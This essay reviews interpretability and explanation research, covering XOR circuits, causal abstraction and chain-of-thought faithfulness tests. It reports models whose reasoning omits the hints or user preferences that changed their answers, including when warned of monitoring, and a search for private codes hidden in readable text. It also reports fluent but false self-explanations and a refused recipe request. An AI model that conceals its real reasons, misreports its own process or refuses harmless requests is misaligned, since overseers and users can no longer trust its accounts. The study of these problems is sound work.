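Two of the new words taught Gemma a human concept. One meant keeping to a requested length, such as 600 to 1,000 words. In tests, Gemma never met the length requirement when the prompt used the ordinary word "ensure", but it did so much more often with the new word. The other meant variety. When guessing a hidden number from 1 to 9, Gemma favoured 5 and 7 so strongly that even 100 guesses gave it only about a 20% chance of success, whereas ten random guesses would give 69%. The new word made its guesses much more varied.

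An explanation needs a word that conveys meaning in the other direction, from the model to people, and only one trial attempted this. Gemma scored several of its own responses to each prompt, and the researchers used the highest and lowest scorers to train a word for what Gemma rates as good. When they asked for responses that were extremely good in this sense, Gemma scored the results 3.8 out of 5 on average, compared with 3.2 when they asked for "extremely not good" ones. When asked for a tiramisu recipe that was not good in this sense, Gemma refused, and refusals were often among its lowest-scoring responses. The word therefore captured something about the model's standards. But the difference was modest, and the trial didn't test whether anyone had learned what the word meant.

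A coined word may help engineers who use it every day, but telling a loan applicant that her file was "high in grelf" explains nothing to her. She may not need the word, though. If a system computes some nameless property of her finances in deciding to refuse her, the entries it used still have names, and the lender can change them and see how the decision responds. Missing vocabulary is a more serious obstacle if the input is a photograph, whose pixels have no names, or if she wants to know how the system reached its decision.

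Some concepts may also be too hard to teach. Hewitt and colleagues accept that a new word works only if the learner can grasp its concept, and they expect the gap to widen as machines surpass people. Yampolskiy predicts that a superintelligent system would have explanations that no human could understand, and compares us to a small child who asks where babies come from, but this analogy is not evidence. The chess result gives some reason for optimism, although the four learners were world champions, so it is weak evidence about what a loan applicant could learn.

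### Many mechanisms for one network

The claim about rival mechanisms has more direct experimental support. In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* (2025), Méloux, Portet and colleagues trained a tiny network to compute XOR, a function that is 1 when exactly one of its two inputs is 1. A system could do this in several ways. It could check that at least one input is 1 and then rule out the case where both are. It could also look separately for "the first without the second" and "the second without the first", and output 1 if it finds either. A sentence describing one of these procedures would be false of a system that used the other.

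The network had two middle layers of three units each, which is small enough for an exhaustive search. The researchers first looked for every circuit, or part of the network, that could compute XOR perfectly on its own, and found 85. They then listed the ways of labelling each circuit's units as logical steps that agreed with the units' activations, and found an average of 535.8 per circuit, or more than 45,000 in all.

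They also searched in the opposite direction, starting with two procedures for computing XOR and looking for groups of units that could correspond to each procedure's steps. To test a match, they replaced the activations of those units with values from another input and checked whether the output changed as the procedure predicted. They found 159 matches that passed perfectly, including some for each procedure.

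As the middle layers grew from two units each to five, the median number of labelled circuits rose from 38 to 910,000, and no network had exactly one. Training a network on up to four tasks at once reduced the number. The researchers had expected this, because a network trained on more tasks should have less spare capacity.

Most of these explanations had passed only a weak test, which required the labels to agree with the activations when the network ran normally but not to predict the effect of changing a unit. Some of the 85 circuits may also be compatible with each other, because a network can contain several parts that can each do the job, like the combination unit and its backup in the loan network. The 159 matches are harder to dismiss because they passed an intervention test.

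XOR is an extreme case because it has only four possible inputs, which provide little behaviour for telling explanations apart. Méloux and colleagues accept that large language models may be different, but think anyone who believes this should demonstrate it. They also found 3,209 circuits in the last layers of a larger network that distinguished handwritten zeros from ones.

### What causal abstraction secures

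The test for the 159 matches comes from the theory of causal abstraction. A procedure is a causal abstraction of a network if there is a map from the network's internal states to the procedure's steps under which changing a state in the network has the same effect as making the corresponding change in the procedure.

The lender's scoring procedure, for example, has two steps:

C = high debt × short time in job

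s = income band − missed payment − 2 × C

Suppose the map assigns C to the first unit of the three-unit network. An engineer runs the network on the refused applicant's form but replaces that unit's result, 1, with the 0 that her brother's form produces. The procedure predicts a score of 1, and the network outputs 1. Interchange intervention accuracy is the share of such swaps that turn out as predicted.

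The map can combine the activations of several units. In the rearranged layer, for example, C is the first activation plus the second minus the third. This map is linear, meaning that it only multiplies activations by fixed numbers and adds the results, but the definition of causal abstraction also allows nonlinear maps.

Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025) prove in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* that the test is empty if the map can be anything at all. Under five assumptions, any procedure that performs a task is a causal abstraction of any network that performs it. The assumptions are that:

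- the possible inputs are countable, as texts are;
- every layer preserves all the information in the input;
- every layer has some state that would produce each possible output;
- the network has enough units, in a suitable order, to match the steps of the procedure;
- the network performs the task correctly.

The second lender's table shows how a map can make a false explanation pass. Someone could define a map that takes the row number, works out whether the applicant in that row has both high debt and a new job, and calls the answer C. To set C to 0 for the refused applicant, the map switches the computer to the row for someone with the same income and missed payment but low debt. The score there is 1, as the procedure predicts. Because the map would be doing the calculation, the two-point deduction would pass every test of this kind at a lender that makes no such deduction.

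Sutter and colleagues found that this also happens in practice. They tested the Pythia family of language models on the task Wang and colleagues had studied, completing a sentence with the right person's name. With a flexible non-linear map, a simple procedure based on the order of the names perfectly matched models that still had random weights and could not do the task. For the two smallest models, the match was worse after training.

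The obvious remedy is to restrict the map. With linear maps, the match was nearly perfect only in a fully trained model, so the test could fail. But this restriction assumes that networks store information linearly, and there is strong evidence that they do not always do so. A linear test may therefore miss some real mechanisms, and Sutter and colleagues see no principled way to decide how complex a map to allow. Still, for someone who wants true explanations, missing a mechanism is a less serious error than finding one in random weights. A researcher can also try the same kind of map on an untrained copy of the network and disregard any success that also occurs there.

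When a restricted map succeeds, researchers know that changing certain states has the effects the procedure predicts, at least on the inputs they tested. But another procedure might also have succeeded, the researchers might have given the steps the wrong names, and the rest of the network might still be relevant.

When several procedures fit the evidence, an explainer can limit the explanation to what they have in common. For example, every procedure for XOR implies that the answer depends on both inputs, so she can safely say that it does. Méloux and colleagues point out that classical mechanics has two formulations that posit different underlying entities but make the same predictions. Such differences don't matter if an explanation only has to help people predict and control a system. But an engineer who wants to know which units to repair can't ignore them, because the competing explanations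 may point to different parts of the network.

### From Dallas to Austin

In 2025, Jack Lindsey and colleagues studied how Claude Haiku 3.5, an Anthropic language model, answered a question about the capital of the state containing Dallas. The answer is Austin, and reaching it takes two steps, from Dallas to Texas and from Texas to its capital. *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* uses the experiment as a benchmark for explanations.

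The researchers drew an attribution graph, a diagram of which internal features contributed to which others. It showed a feature associated with Texas becoming active before the model produced "Austin". To test the hypothesis that the model had reached its answer through Texas, they replaced the Texas feature with one for California, and the model answered "Sacramento".

"The model got from Dallas to Austin by way of Texas" is a short sentence in ordinary words about a computation spread over many units. It was also tested in a way that could have shown it to be false. If the model had memorised "Austin" as the answer to this question, there would have been no reason to expect that swapping Texas for California inside the model would produce the capital of California. The sentence's shortness does not count against it, because it can be true without describing what the model does with other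 questions.

One limit of the experiment is that the features in the graph belong to a substitute model, called a cross-layer transcoder, which researchers train to imitate the original in a form whose components they can see. The substitute might produce the same outputs by different steps, as the two lenders do. The swap makes this less likely, because the original model produced "Sacramento", and a misleading substitute would tend to predict effects that the original does not show. But the researchers were still manipulating the substitute's features.

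The label "Texas" could be wrong too. If an internal state is active whenever a prompt mentions Dallas, Houston or El Paso, it might stand for Texas, for those three cities or for large cities in the southern United States. Further prompts, such as one that mentions the Lone Star State but no city, could help to decide which.

The sentence also describes only part of what happened. The activation at that point encodes much more than Texas, and the sentence leaves out how the model recognised that the question was about a capital. A test on one prompt does not establish that the model would reach its answer the same way if the prompt mentioned Houston.

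The most serious practical limit is the work involved. The graph required a great deal of human effort for one prompt, in addition to training the transcoder, while a commercial model has millions of internal features and people use it billions of times a day. Natural language autoencoders are appealing partly because they produce descriptions without this labour.

### The version that survives

One well-tested sentence is enough to refute the claim that distributed computation can never be put into words. But Texas was an easy case, because it has a name and the question has an obvious middle step. The experiment is little help in explaining why AlphaGo played its 37th move.

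A narrower version of the argument still holds. No short account can be true of everything a large language model would do. For some individual decisions, the causes may be too complicated to summarise, or may involve a concept that the person asking could not easily learn. Nobody can identify these decisions from the size of the network, so a company that uses such a model cannot promise in advance that every decision will have an explanation its customers can follow.

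Even when a true sentence about the mechanism exists, finding and checking it may take more work than the decision justifies. A bank whose language model refuses an application can rerun the model in seconds with the applicant's debt set low and report what changed, but it could not have researchers trace the mechanism behind every refusal.

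## Whether a system's own account of its decision can be trusted

A bank that finds it too expensive to trace the mechanism behind every loan refusal can still ask its language model why it refused, and get an answer in seconds. An applicant would probably treat the model's answer like a loan officer's, assuming that whoever made a decision knows why they made it. Psychologists have tested this assumption on people and found that it is often false.

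### What people know about their own reasons

In one experiment from the 1970s, researchers laid four identical pairs of nylon stockings side by side and asked shoppers which was the best. Shoppers chose the pair on the far right almost four times as often as the pair on the far left. None gave position as a reason, and when the researchers suggested that it had affected their choice, nearly all denied it.

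*Telling More Than We Can Know* (Nisbett and Wilson, 1977) used experiments of this kind to argue that people may have little or no direct access to the mental processes behind their judgements. On this view, a shopper explains her choice by working out what would plausibly lead someone to make it, such as a finer knit. Her explanation can still be right, because plausible causes are often the real ones.

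If people explain their judgements by guessing at plausible reasons, an outsider who knows the situation should come up with the same reasons. Nisbett and Nancy Bellows tested this with a female job applicant's file, varying details such as whether she was attractive and whether she had spilled coffee at her interview. Participants judged her and said how much each detail had influenced them. For most judgements, their reports had little relation to the details' actual effects but closely matched the guesses of people who had not seen the file. Critics later reanalysed the results with different statistics and concluded that participants did have some access to their own reasons, so it is disputed how poorly people know them.

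Johansson, Hall and colleagues (2006), in *How something can be said about Telling More Than We Can Know*, called Nisbett and Wilson's article perhaps the most cited in the recent history of consciousness studies, but complained that no research programme was continuing its work. In an experiment published the year before, they showed people pairs of photographs of faces and asked which face was more attractive. On some trials they used a conjuring trick to hand over the rejected photograph, then asked why the person had chosen it. Participants noticed no more than about a quarter of the switches. When they missed a switch, they defended a choice they had not made, sometimes citing a feature, such as earrings, that only the rejected face had. The effect is known as choice blindness.

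These people were confabulating, which means making fluent but false statements without intending to deceive. Wilson and Dunn, in *Self-Knowledge*, accept that people sometimes push unwanted thoughts out of mind, but think people more often lack self-knowledge because much of the mind is inaccessible to consciousness. A false explanation is therefore only weak evidence that the speaker is hiding something.

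Anders Ericsson and Herbert Simon argued in 1980 that verbal reports can be good evidence when people think aloud while solving a problem, reporting what they are attending to at the time. People asked afterwards why they did something may have to infer the answer. The two sides of this debate are partly compatible, although Hurlburt (1990), in *Sampling Normal and Schizophrenic Inner Experience*, treats it as typical of polarised positions on introspection. The shoppers could have truthfully reported feeling the fabric, even if they did not know why they preferred the pair on the right.

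A language model's chain of thought resembles thinking aloud, and an explanation it writes after deciding resembles a person's answer to "why?". The resemblance is limited, because the way a model produces its chain of thought does not guarantee that the text matches what its layers are computing.

### Thirty-six plus fifty-nine

Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025), in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, found a close machine counterpart to these failures. They asked Claude Haiku 3.5, the model from the Dallas experiment, to add 36 and 59. Their attribution graph showed two parallel routes that together gave 95. One estimated the total, and the other determined that a number ending in 6 plus a number ending in 9 must end in 5. When the researchers asked how it had reached the answer, the model wrote that it had added 6 and 9 to get 15, carried the 1 and then added the tens.

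That is a correct way to add, but the graph showed no carried 1. Anthropic suggests that the model learned to explain arithmetic from explanations people had written, but had to develop its own method of doing sums during training. If so, its explanation came from a general idea of how people add, much as the shoppers' explanations came from a general idea of what makes stockings good.

In this case, the model answered immediately. If it had first written out the carrying, it would have produced the total from text that included those steps, and the same description might have been true. The example also covers only one small model and one kind of sum, so it shows that a fluent self-explanation can be false about the mechanism, but not how often this happens.

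### Planting a reason and looking for it

Tracing a mechanism takes so much work that most researchers have tested self-explanations by a simpler method. They add something to the input that changes the answer, then check whether the explanation mentions it.

*Faithfulness Tests for Natural Language Explanations* (Atanasova, Camburu and colleagues, 2023) tested explanations from small models that judged how two sentences were related. In one pair, the first sentence described a man in a black suit playing an instrument, and the second read "A tall person in a suit". A model called the pair neutral because not all men are tall. When the researchers inserted "blue" before "suit" in the second sentence, the model changed its answer to contradiction, which is reasonable, but its explanation was "A man is not a tall person", which doesn't mention the color.

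Atanasova and colleagues searched for words that changed a system's answer but went unmentioned in its explanation. Across three sets of questions, the highest rates at which they found such words ranged from 37% to 59% of all test cases. They warn against reading these as overall rates of unfaithfulness, because the test covers only explanations of the changed answers and depends on how well the search finds words that change them.

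Their other test checked whether a model's answers were consistent with its explanations. One model denied that a crowd outside a building must be having a chat, and explained, "Just because people are talking does not mean they are having a chat." When the researchers then gave it only "People are talking" and "They are having a chat", it answered that the second followed from the first.

Larger models made similar omissions. In 2023, Miles Turpin and colleagues wrote prompts in which the correct option in every worked example was (A). Models then tended to choose (A) for new questions too, and justified it with reasoning that hardly ever mentioned the pattern. In the same year, Tamera Lanham and colleagues cut a model's reasoning short, inserted a mistake into it, paraphrased it or replaced it with meaningless dots, and then checked whether the answer changed. If a model gives the same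 answer despite a serious mistake in the altered reasoning, it probably did not rely on that reasoning. How much the models relied on their reasoning varied widely from task to task.

Companies then began to train reasoning models, which write long chains of thought before they answer. Yanda Chen and colleagues at Anthropic tested two of them in 2025 with hints, such as a claim that a Stanford professor favoured one option. When a hint had changed the answer, Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned it 25% of the time and DeepSeek R1 39%.

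A model used by a company gets information from sources other than the question, such as emails and search results. Gema, Rajani and colleagues (2026), in *Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness of Reasoning Models Varies...*, tested whether the source affects what the model's reasoning discloses. One scenario concerned a county board's vote on resettling Afghan refugees. The model also received evidence of the user's politics, either as a plain summary or as raw material such as a browser history. This evidence came either in the user's message or, with the same wording, as the result of a tool that looked up the user's files. The researchers counted how often the reasoning included an explicit decision to fit the answer to the user's preference. This is stricter than counting mentions of the preference, because the reasoning can mention it without recording that the model acted on it.

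All 15 models stated this decision less often when they had to infer the preference than when they received a summary. They also stated it less often when the evidence came through a tool, by between 8 percentage points (GLM 5.2) and 77 (OLMo 3.1-32B). Across all answers, models more often followed the preference without stating the decision when the evidence came through a tool. Telling them that someone would monitor their reasoning changed that difference by at most 7 points. A bank's model might therefore be less likely to state that it followed a manager's dislike of restaurant owners if it found that dislike in his emails than if he had written it on the application.

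The absolute rates are less certain than the comparisons, because a second automatic judge gave higher rates for every model. There were two possible sides, and only 43% to 58% of answers took the one the evidence favoured. Some of these answers may have matched the preference by coincidence, in which case the reasoning had no decision to record.

### Reasoning written after the answer is settled

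A decision that the model writes down before its answer may still come too late in the text to have affected that answer. In *Beyond the Commitment Boundary*, Scalena, Candussio and colleagues (2026) cut off chains of thought after each sentence and made the model answer immediately. They studied problems in mathematics, logic and science, and kept only cases where reasoning had improved the model's performance.

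A model's confidence in its final answer usually jumped at a single sentence, called the commitment boundary. A Gemma 4 model often reached it after 13% to 23% of its reasoning, and OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b after 43% to 68%. The text after this point often expressed doubt or announced a check, but stopping the model before it wrote that text made almost no difference to the answer.

To test this further, Scalena and colleagues changed numbers at random in gpt-oss-20b's reasoning on competition mathematics:

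| Share of numbers changed | Same answer, changes before the boundary | Same answer, changes after it |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 61% | 95% |
| 50% | 27% | 72% |

The later text clearly mattered less, although the bottom row suggests that it had some effect, since enough errors in it changed more than a quarter of the answers. A real check that finds no mistake would also leave the answer unchanged, so an unchanged answer does not prove that the check was fake. But an applicant who read "Let me look at her income again" near the end of a refusal would assume that her income could still have changed the decision, and for many chains of thought this would be wrong.

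Readers are unlikely to notice unfaithful reasoning from the text alone. Wang, He and colleagues (2026) tested ways of detecting it in *Verbalising Model's Computation for Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness Detection*, using five collections of reasoning labelled as faithful or unfaithful. On reasoning by a Qwen3 model, a language model that judged only the text had an accuracy between 44% and 67%, where guessing would give 50%. A detector that used the network's internal states averaged about 75%.

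### Whether leaving out a hint makes an explanation untrue

In *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?*, Zaman and Srivastava (2025) argue that researchers confuse unfaithfulness with incompleteness when they call reasoning unfaithful because it omits a hint. A network's computation is spread over many units, so any account of it in sentences has to leave things out. Similarly, a refusal letter that mentions only the applicant's debt can be true even if it omits other reasons.

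Zaman and Srivastava first reproduced the usual result with three small models. They suggested an answer through a hint, which was a professor's opinion, an answer hidden in the question's formatting code, or black squares beside the suggested option. When a model switched to the suggested answer, its reasoning did not mention the hint at least 80% of the time. The true figure may be lower, because the automatic judge missed most of the mentions that they found by hand. However, their later results held when they used only reasoning that contained none of the hint's words.

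Replacing this supposedly unfaithful reasoning with three dots changed more than 20% of the answers in many settings and 60% in one, so the reasoning had contributed to those answers even though it didn't mention the hint.

Another test gave each model more chances to mention it. Suppose a model follows the hint in n of its attempts at a question and mentions it in c of them. The probability that at least one of k attempts, picked at random from the n, mentions the hint is:

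faithful@k = 1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k)

Here C(n, k) is the number of ways to pick k attempts from n. When the hint was a professor's opinion, a Gemma model's result rose to nearly 0.9 with 16 attempts, while the other two models stayed below 0.5. Extra attempts made little difference for the other two hints. Zaman and Srivastava argue that if the model were truly unfaithful, further attempts would not reveal the hint.

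Finally, they separated two ways in which a hint could affect the answer. Let p be the probability that the model gives the suggested answer:

direct effect = p(question with hint, original reasoning) − p(original question, original reasoning)

indirect effect = p(original question, reasoning written with hint) − p(original question, original reasoning)

The indirect effect of the professor's opinion was reliably different from zero for every model and task, even though the reasoning never mentioned the professor. The reasoning therefore did more than justify an answer that the opinion had already determined.

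The evidence from repeated attempts is weak. If a model mentions a hint by chance in 10% of attempts, the probability of at least one mention in 16 attempts is 1 − 0.9¹⁶, or about 81%. At 0.2%, the probability is about 3%. A model that mentions hints at random, at a rate that depends on the hint, could therefore produce both the rising and the flat results. An applicant also receives one explanation, not the best of 16. And by the same reasoning, where extra attempts made little difference, the result is evidence of real unfaithfulness.

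The indirect effect shows that the hint influenced the decision through the reasoning, but not that the reasoning described this influence. Suppose a manager leaves a note in the applicant's file saying that he would turn her down. The model writes a paragraph that dwells on her missed payment, then refuses her. If someone pasted that paragraph into a file without the note, the model might refuse again, so the paragraph helped cause the refusal. But the applicant who reads it will conclude that she was refused because of her missed payment and that nobody's opinion affected the decision. By Jacovi and Goldberg's standard, an explanation must match the causes that readers take it to describe, so the paragraph is unfaithful.

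Zaman and Srivastava argue that a chain of thought is not necessarily unfaithful just because it doesn't mention the hint, though they do not claim that all chains of thought are faithful. They are right, because faithfulness also depends on what else the text conveys. "Her missed payment was one factor" is merely incomplete if it leaves out the note, while "On the evidence in her file, refusal is the only option" is false if the note changed the decision. Even an incomplete explanation can mislead in practice, because the researchers chose these hints for changing the answer, and a reader who does not know about the hint will wrongly expect the same answer without it.

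### Explanations that help an observer predict

Hint tests have another drawback, which *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* points out. New models fall for planted hints less often, so the tests find less and less to measure. *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* instead tests simulatability, or how well an explanation lets an observer predict related answers. Its score is the normalized simulatability gain (NSG):

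NSG = (accuracy with explanation − accuracy without) / (1 − accuracy without)

Suppose observers correctly predict 80% of a model's answers without its explanations and 86% with them. The explanations removed 6 of the 20 points of error, so the NSG is 30%. A score of 100% would mean perfect prediction, 0% would mean that the explanations didn't help, and a negative score would mean that they misled the observers.

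The researchers took 1,000 pairs of cases from each of seven datasets, including records of heart disease, diabetes, incomes and employees who might leave their jobs, and moral dilemmas about a self-driving car. In the medical and business datasets, both cases in a pair were real records that differed in at most two entries. Using real records avoids a weakness of earlier tests, which inserted random words and so could produce cases that would never occur.

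The study tested 18 models from the Qwen 3, Gemma 3, GPT-5, Claude 4.5 and Gemini 3 families. Each model answered a yes-or-no question about the first of two cases and explained its answer. Five observer models, some of them also among the 18, predicted that model's answer to the second case, once without the explanation and once with it.

Every model's explanations helped observers predict its answers. Accuracy rose by 3.8 to 10.8 percentage points, and the NSG ranged from 11.0% to 36.5%. The average NSG was highest for the diabetes questions, at 42.8%, and lowest for the moral dilemmas, at 6.0%. Part of the remaining error was unavoidable, because models do not always give the same answer to the same question. Even an observer who always predicted Qwen3-32B's most likely answer would have scored only 77.8%, compared with 35.6% for observers who saw its explanations.

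Some explanations were highly misleading, defined in the study as causing all five observers to predict wrongly. The rate among the models listed ranged from 5.8% for Gemini 3 Flash to 15.1% for the smallest Qwen model, and it was 7.7% for GPT-5.2.

In one case given to GPT-5.2, a car would kill four men if it continued straight ahead and four women if it swerved. GPT-5.2 chose to continue, and explained that since the numbers were equal, it would follow the principle of not taking active measures. When the researchers swapped the men and the women, it chose to swerve. The four men died in both versions, so the stated principle cannot have determined its choice. Claude Opus 4.5 gave a similarly misleading explanation for the same dilemma.

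The wider results give little support to the idea that models hide their prejudices. On the income questions, observers were more likely to go badly wrong when the second person had a different education or occupation, but not when the person's sex or race differed. The researchers think most failures happen because it is difficult to describe how the main factors work.

A bank could use a model's explanation of its own decision as a list of reasons to check. If the explanation attributes a rejection to the applicant's new job, a clerk can change that entry and run the application again. This would expose many false reasons, but it would not reveal a reason the explanation left out.

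### What better predictions establish

An explanation can help people predict a system's answers without accurately describing its mechanism, as in the example of the lender with the table. In the arithmetic case, which involves a real model, someone who believed that Claude Haiku 3.5 carried the 1 would correctly predict its answers to other sums, because carrying and the model's actual method both give the right total.

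*A Positive Case for Faithfulness* recognises that any plausible explanation might help an observer, whoever wrote it. The researchers therefore replaced each self-explanation with one by a model from another family that had given the same answer, and compared the NSG for the top three models in each family:

| Model family | Explanation by the model itself | Explanation by an outside model | Advantage in percentage points |
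|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3 | 34.2% | 31.2% | 3.0 |
| Gemma 3 | 35.0% | 33.2% | 1.7 |
| GPT-5 | 35.9% | 31.7% | 4.3 |
| Claude 4.5 | 30.2% | 28.0% | 2.3 |
| Gemini 3 | 32.9% | 30.2% | 2.7 |

Self-explanations did better in every family, even when the outside models were stronger. The researchers conclude that models have some knowledge of themselves that outsiders lack. The advantage is statistically reliable but small. Outside explanations achieved 88% to 95% of the gain, so most of what made the self-explanations useful was available to any capable model given the question and the answer.

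This is close to what Nisbett and Bellows found with the job application, where outsiders gave much the same reasons as the people who had made the judgements. The outsiders' explanations still have some value, since they often identify the real factors. But only the last few points of an NSG of 35% are evidence of anything like self-knowledge, so the score does not mean that a model has observed 35% of its own reasoning.

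The result also fits Mayne and colleagues' finding that models seldom identify the smallest change that would reverse their answers. A model may be able to describe roughly which considerations affect its answer without being able to identify the point at which that answer would change. The rough description would help an observer more often than not, but an applicant who wants to know whether paying off her debts would get her the loan needs the more exact information.

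### Privileged access

The privileged access hypothesis holds that a model can draw on information about itself that its behaviour does not reveal. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of research on the inner workings of models, states the hypothesis but adds that the model may need suitable prompting or training. The small advantage in the table is consistent with the hypothesis. Some of it may arise because a reasoning model can consult its own chain of thought, which outsiders did not see. However, the Gemma models wrote no chain of thought and still had an advantage of 1.7 points.

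Felix Binder and colleagues obtained more direct evidence in 2024. They trained models to predict their own answers to hypothetical questions, and trained other models on the same records of those answers. The models predicted their own answers better than the other models did.

Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel (2026), in *Can LLMs Introspect?*, point out that a model could do this by simulating its own response. Similarly, a person can predict what she would order at a restaurant by imagining reading the menu, without learning why she prefers fish. They accept that such simulation involves privileged access, but argue that introspection in a strong sense also requires second-order computation, in which the model represents facts about its own internal states rather than merely using them. A model that labels a film review as positive uses its internal states to do so, but reports only on the review.

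In 2025, Jack Lindsey of Anthropic tested whether Claude models could notice changes to their activations. He added the pattern for a concept to a model's activations and asked the model whether it detected an injected thought. The best models detected it about a fifth of the time. The prompt did not reveal the added concept, so a correct report had to depend on the model's internal state.

Singh and colleagues doubt that these reports were specifically about the activations. In Lindsey's experiment, every change to the activations also made the model's state unusual, so a model that could detect only that something was odd would have given the same answers. They added a condition in which they used the prompt to push the model towards a concept, without editing its activations. Four open models often reported an injection here too, even when their instructions explained the difference. They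 could not repeat the test on the Claude models Lindsey had used, so the result offers an alternative explanation of his findings but does not refute them.

Singh and colleagues also re-examined an experiment by Li Ji-An and colleagues in which a model read sentences such as "I told my baby I hated her when she cried" and predicted labels derived from its own activations. A simple classifier that saw only an encoding of the words did at least as well as the model, which suggests that success did not require access to those activations, although it had seemed to. When they used labels unrelated to the meaning of the sentences, the model's accuracy fell almost to what it would get by always giving the most common label.

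*Understanding AI from the Inside* also reports that models were no better at judging their own sampling temperature than at judging other models'. Sampling temperature is a setting that controls how random a model's word choices are.

The evidence for introspection in the strong sense is therefore poor. But an applicant needs a true account of why her bank's model refused her, and the model could give one without such introspection if training had taught it facts about how it decides.

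### Training models to explain themselves

Plunkett and colleagues showed in 2025 that a model can report facts of this kind. They trained models to choose between options, such as imaginary flats, using a randomly generated weight for each feature. The models could then report the weights fairly accurately. Because the weights were random, a general idea of what people want in a flat would not have been enough to infer them. In the loan example, a similar model would learn the lender's formula from past decisions and then report how much a missed payment counted. According to Singh and colleagues, the researchers accept that the models may have been recalling stored knowledge rather than observing a decision as they made it.

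*Training Language Models to Explain Their Own Computations* (2025) describes training models to say what an internal feature represents and how replacing an activation or removing part of the input changes the output. Researchers can check these statements against the results of actual interventions, so a model cannot succeed just by sounding convincing. Models explained themselves better than other models trained to explain them did, even when the other models were larger.

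The models generally needed this training, so the result is not evidence that an ordinary chatbot's explanations are true. The outside models also explained another model's features better the more similar they were to it, which suggests that the advantage comes from sharing the target's internal code rather than from an ability to observe oneself. For someone who wants true explanations, the source of the advantage matters less than its size, but the training covered short statements about particular components, and nobody has shown that it produces a true account of a whole decision.

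Hase and Potts (2026), in *Counterfactual Simulation Training for Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness*, train a model's chain of thought to disclose what influenced its answer. They add a cue to a question, such as a professor's opinion, and let the model reason and answer. Another model then reads the reasoning and predicts how the first would have answered without the cue. If the prediction is right, the reasoning counts as a good example. If it is wrong, the first model rewrites its reasoning, for example to state that the cue influenced it, and trains on the corrected version. The method discourages the model from leaving out that it followed the professor's opinion, but does not discourage it from following that opinion.

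A model should not learn to blame the cue every time, so Hase and Potts score the results like this:

G-mean = √(share of real influences detected × share of non-influences correctly ruled out)

A model would score 0 if its reasoning always gave the cue as the reason for its answer, or if it never did. Training raised the score by about 35 points on a scale from 0 to 100, and the score also improved for kinds of cue that were not used in training. When the second question differed from the first in more general ways, such as asking for the least of something instead of the most, the accuracy of predictions rose by only 2 points. The benefit also did not extend to cues against an answer.

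The results suggest that training mainly taught the model to report one type of influence. If the model had gained a general ability to recognise its reasons, it should not matter much whether a professor recommends an answer or warns against it. Zaman and Srivastava had warned that developers would train models to mention artificial hints instead of the factors that matter in real use.

Other tests of faithfulness have the same problem. Sun, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Investigating the Interplay between Contextual and Parametric Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness under Optimization*, trained three small models to do well on one test at a time. Some of the tests altered the text of the reasoning, as Lanham's did. Training on one of these improved performance on another in only 45 of 72 comparisons on one dataset and 51 of 72 on a second. Another kind of test removes the knowledge behind a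 reasoning step from the network and checks whether the answer changes. Training on this kind improved performance on the text-based tests in 24 of 30 comparisons on the first dataset and 23 of 25 on the second. A developer who claims that training has made a model's explanations more faithful therefore needs to show the improvement on tests that the training did not use.

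## Descriptions of internal states produced by a second model

A lender that doubts its language model's explanation for refusing a loan could look for the reason in the model's activations. Natural language autoencoders, which Anthropic introduced in May 2026, use a second model to interpret activations, which specialists did by hand in the Dallas experiment.

### From activation to text and back

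To build one, Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, made two copies of the language model they wanted to study. One copy, the verbaliser, writes the text, and the other, the reconstructor, rebuilds the activation from it. Each round of training has four steps:

1. The original model reads a piece of text, and the researchers record its activation at one token and one layer, usually about two-thirds of the way through the network.
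2. They insert the activation into a fixed prompt, where the numbers for a word would normally go, and the verbaliser writes a few short passages about it.
3. The reconstructor reads only those passages and produces a list of numbers.
4. The verbaliser earns a higher reward the closer this list is to the original activation, and the training procedure adjusts the reconstructor to bring the two closer still.

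Nobody has to supply a correct description, because the activation itself serves as the answer key. The quantity that training reduces is the loss:

L = E[‖h − AR(z)‖²]

Here h is the original activation, z is the text and AR(z) is the reconstructor's attempt. The bars and the square mean that one subtracts one list from the other, squares each difference and adds up the squares. E averages the result over many activations and texts. To make the loss easier to interpret, the researchers compare it with the error from always guessing the average activation, h̄:

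FVE = 1 − L / E[‖h − h̄‖²]

This is the fraction of variance explained. It is 1 for a perfect reconstruction and 0 for one no better than guessing the average.

A high value does not mean that the text covers what matters to a decision. In the three-unit loan network, the refused applicant's activation is (1, 2, 1), for the combination of debt and a new job, the income band and the missed payment. Suppose the text gives only the income band, so the reconstructor fills in the average for the other two units. If all 32 combinations of entries are equally common, the loss is about 0.44, compared with 1.69 for guessing the average throughout. The FVE is 1 − 0.44/1.69, or 0.74, even though the text leaves out everything that counted against her. Income simply varies more than the other two units do. (Anthropic's researchers also rescale every activation to the same length, which this example ignores.)

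Nothing in the formula requires the text to be in English, or even to be about the activation. Two additions keep the text readable. First, before the main training, Claude Opus 4.5 reads snippets of text and lists the features that a language model would probably use to predict what comes next. The researchers train both copies on pairs of these lists and the matching activations. This warm start gives an FVE of 0.3 to 0.4, and the main training raises it to between 0.6 and 0.8. Second, during the main training, they penalise the verbaliser for drifting away from ordinary writing. In some early runs without the warm start, the text became garbled while the FVE kept rising.

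The two copies could still have passed information in a private code within readable English. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues looked for one by paraphrasing the descriptions, shuffling their bullet points and translating them into French. These changes should destroy most codes that depend on exact wording, but they lowered the FVE only slightly.

### Findings that other methods confirmed

The researchers asked Claude Opus 4.6 to complete a couplet whose first line mentions a carrot and ends with "grab it". The description of the model's activation at the line break already mentioned a rabbit, before the model had written any of the second line. To test whether this plan affected the output, they edited the description, changing "rabbit" to "mouse", "habit" to "house" and "carrots" to "cheese". They used the reconstructor to turn both versions back into activations, then added the difference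 between the two to the model's activation at the line break. About half the time, the model then ended the couplet as expected from the edit, most often with "mouse" or "house". Some of the other endings were odd, and replacing the activation entirely with the reconstructed one had no effect on this model.

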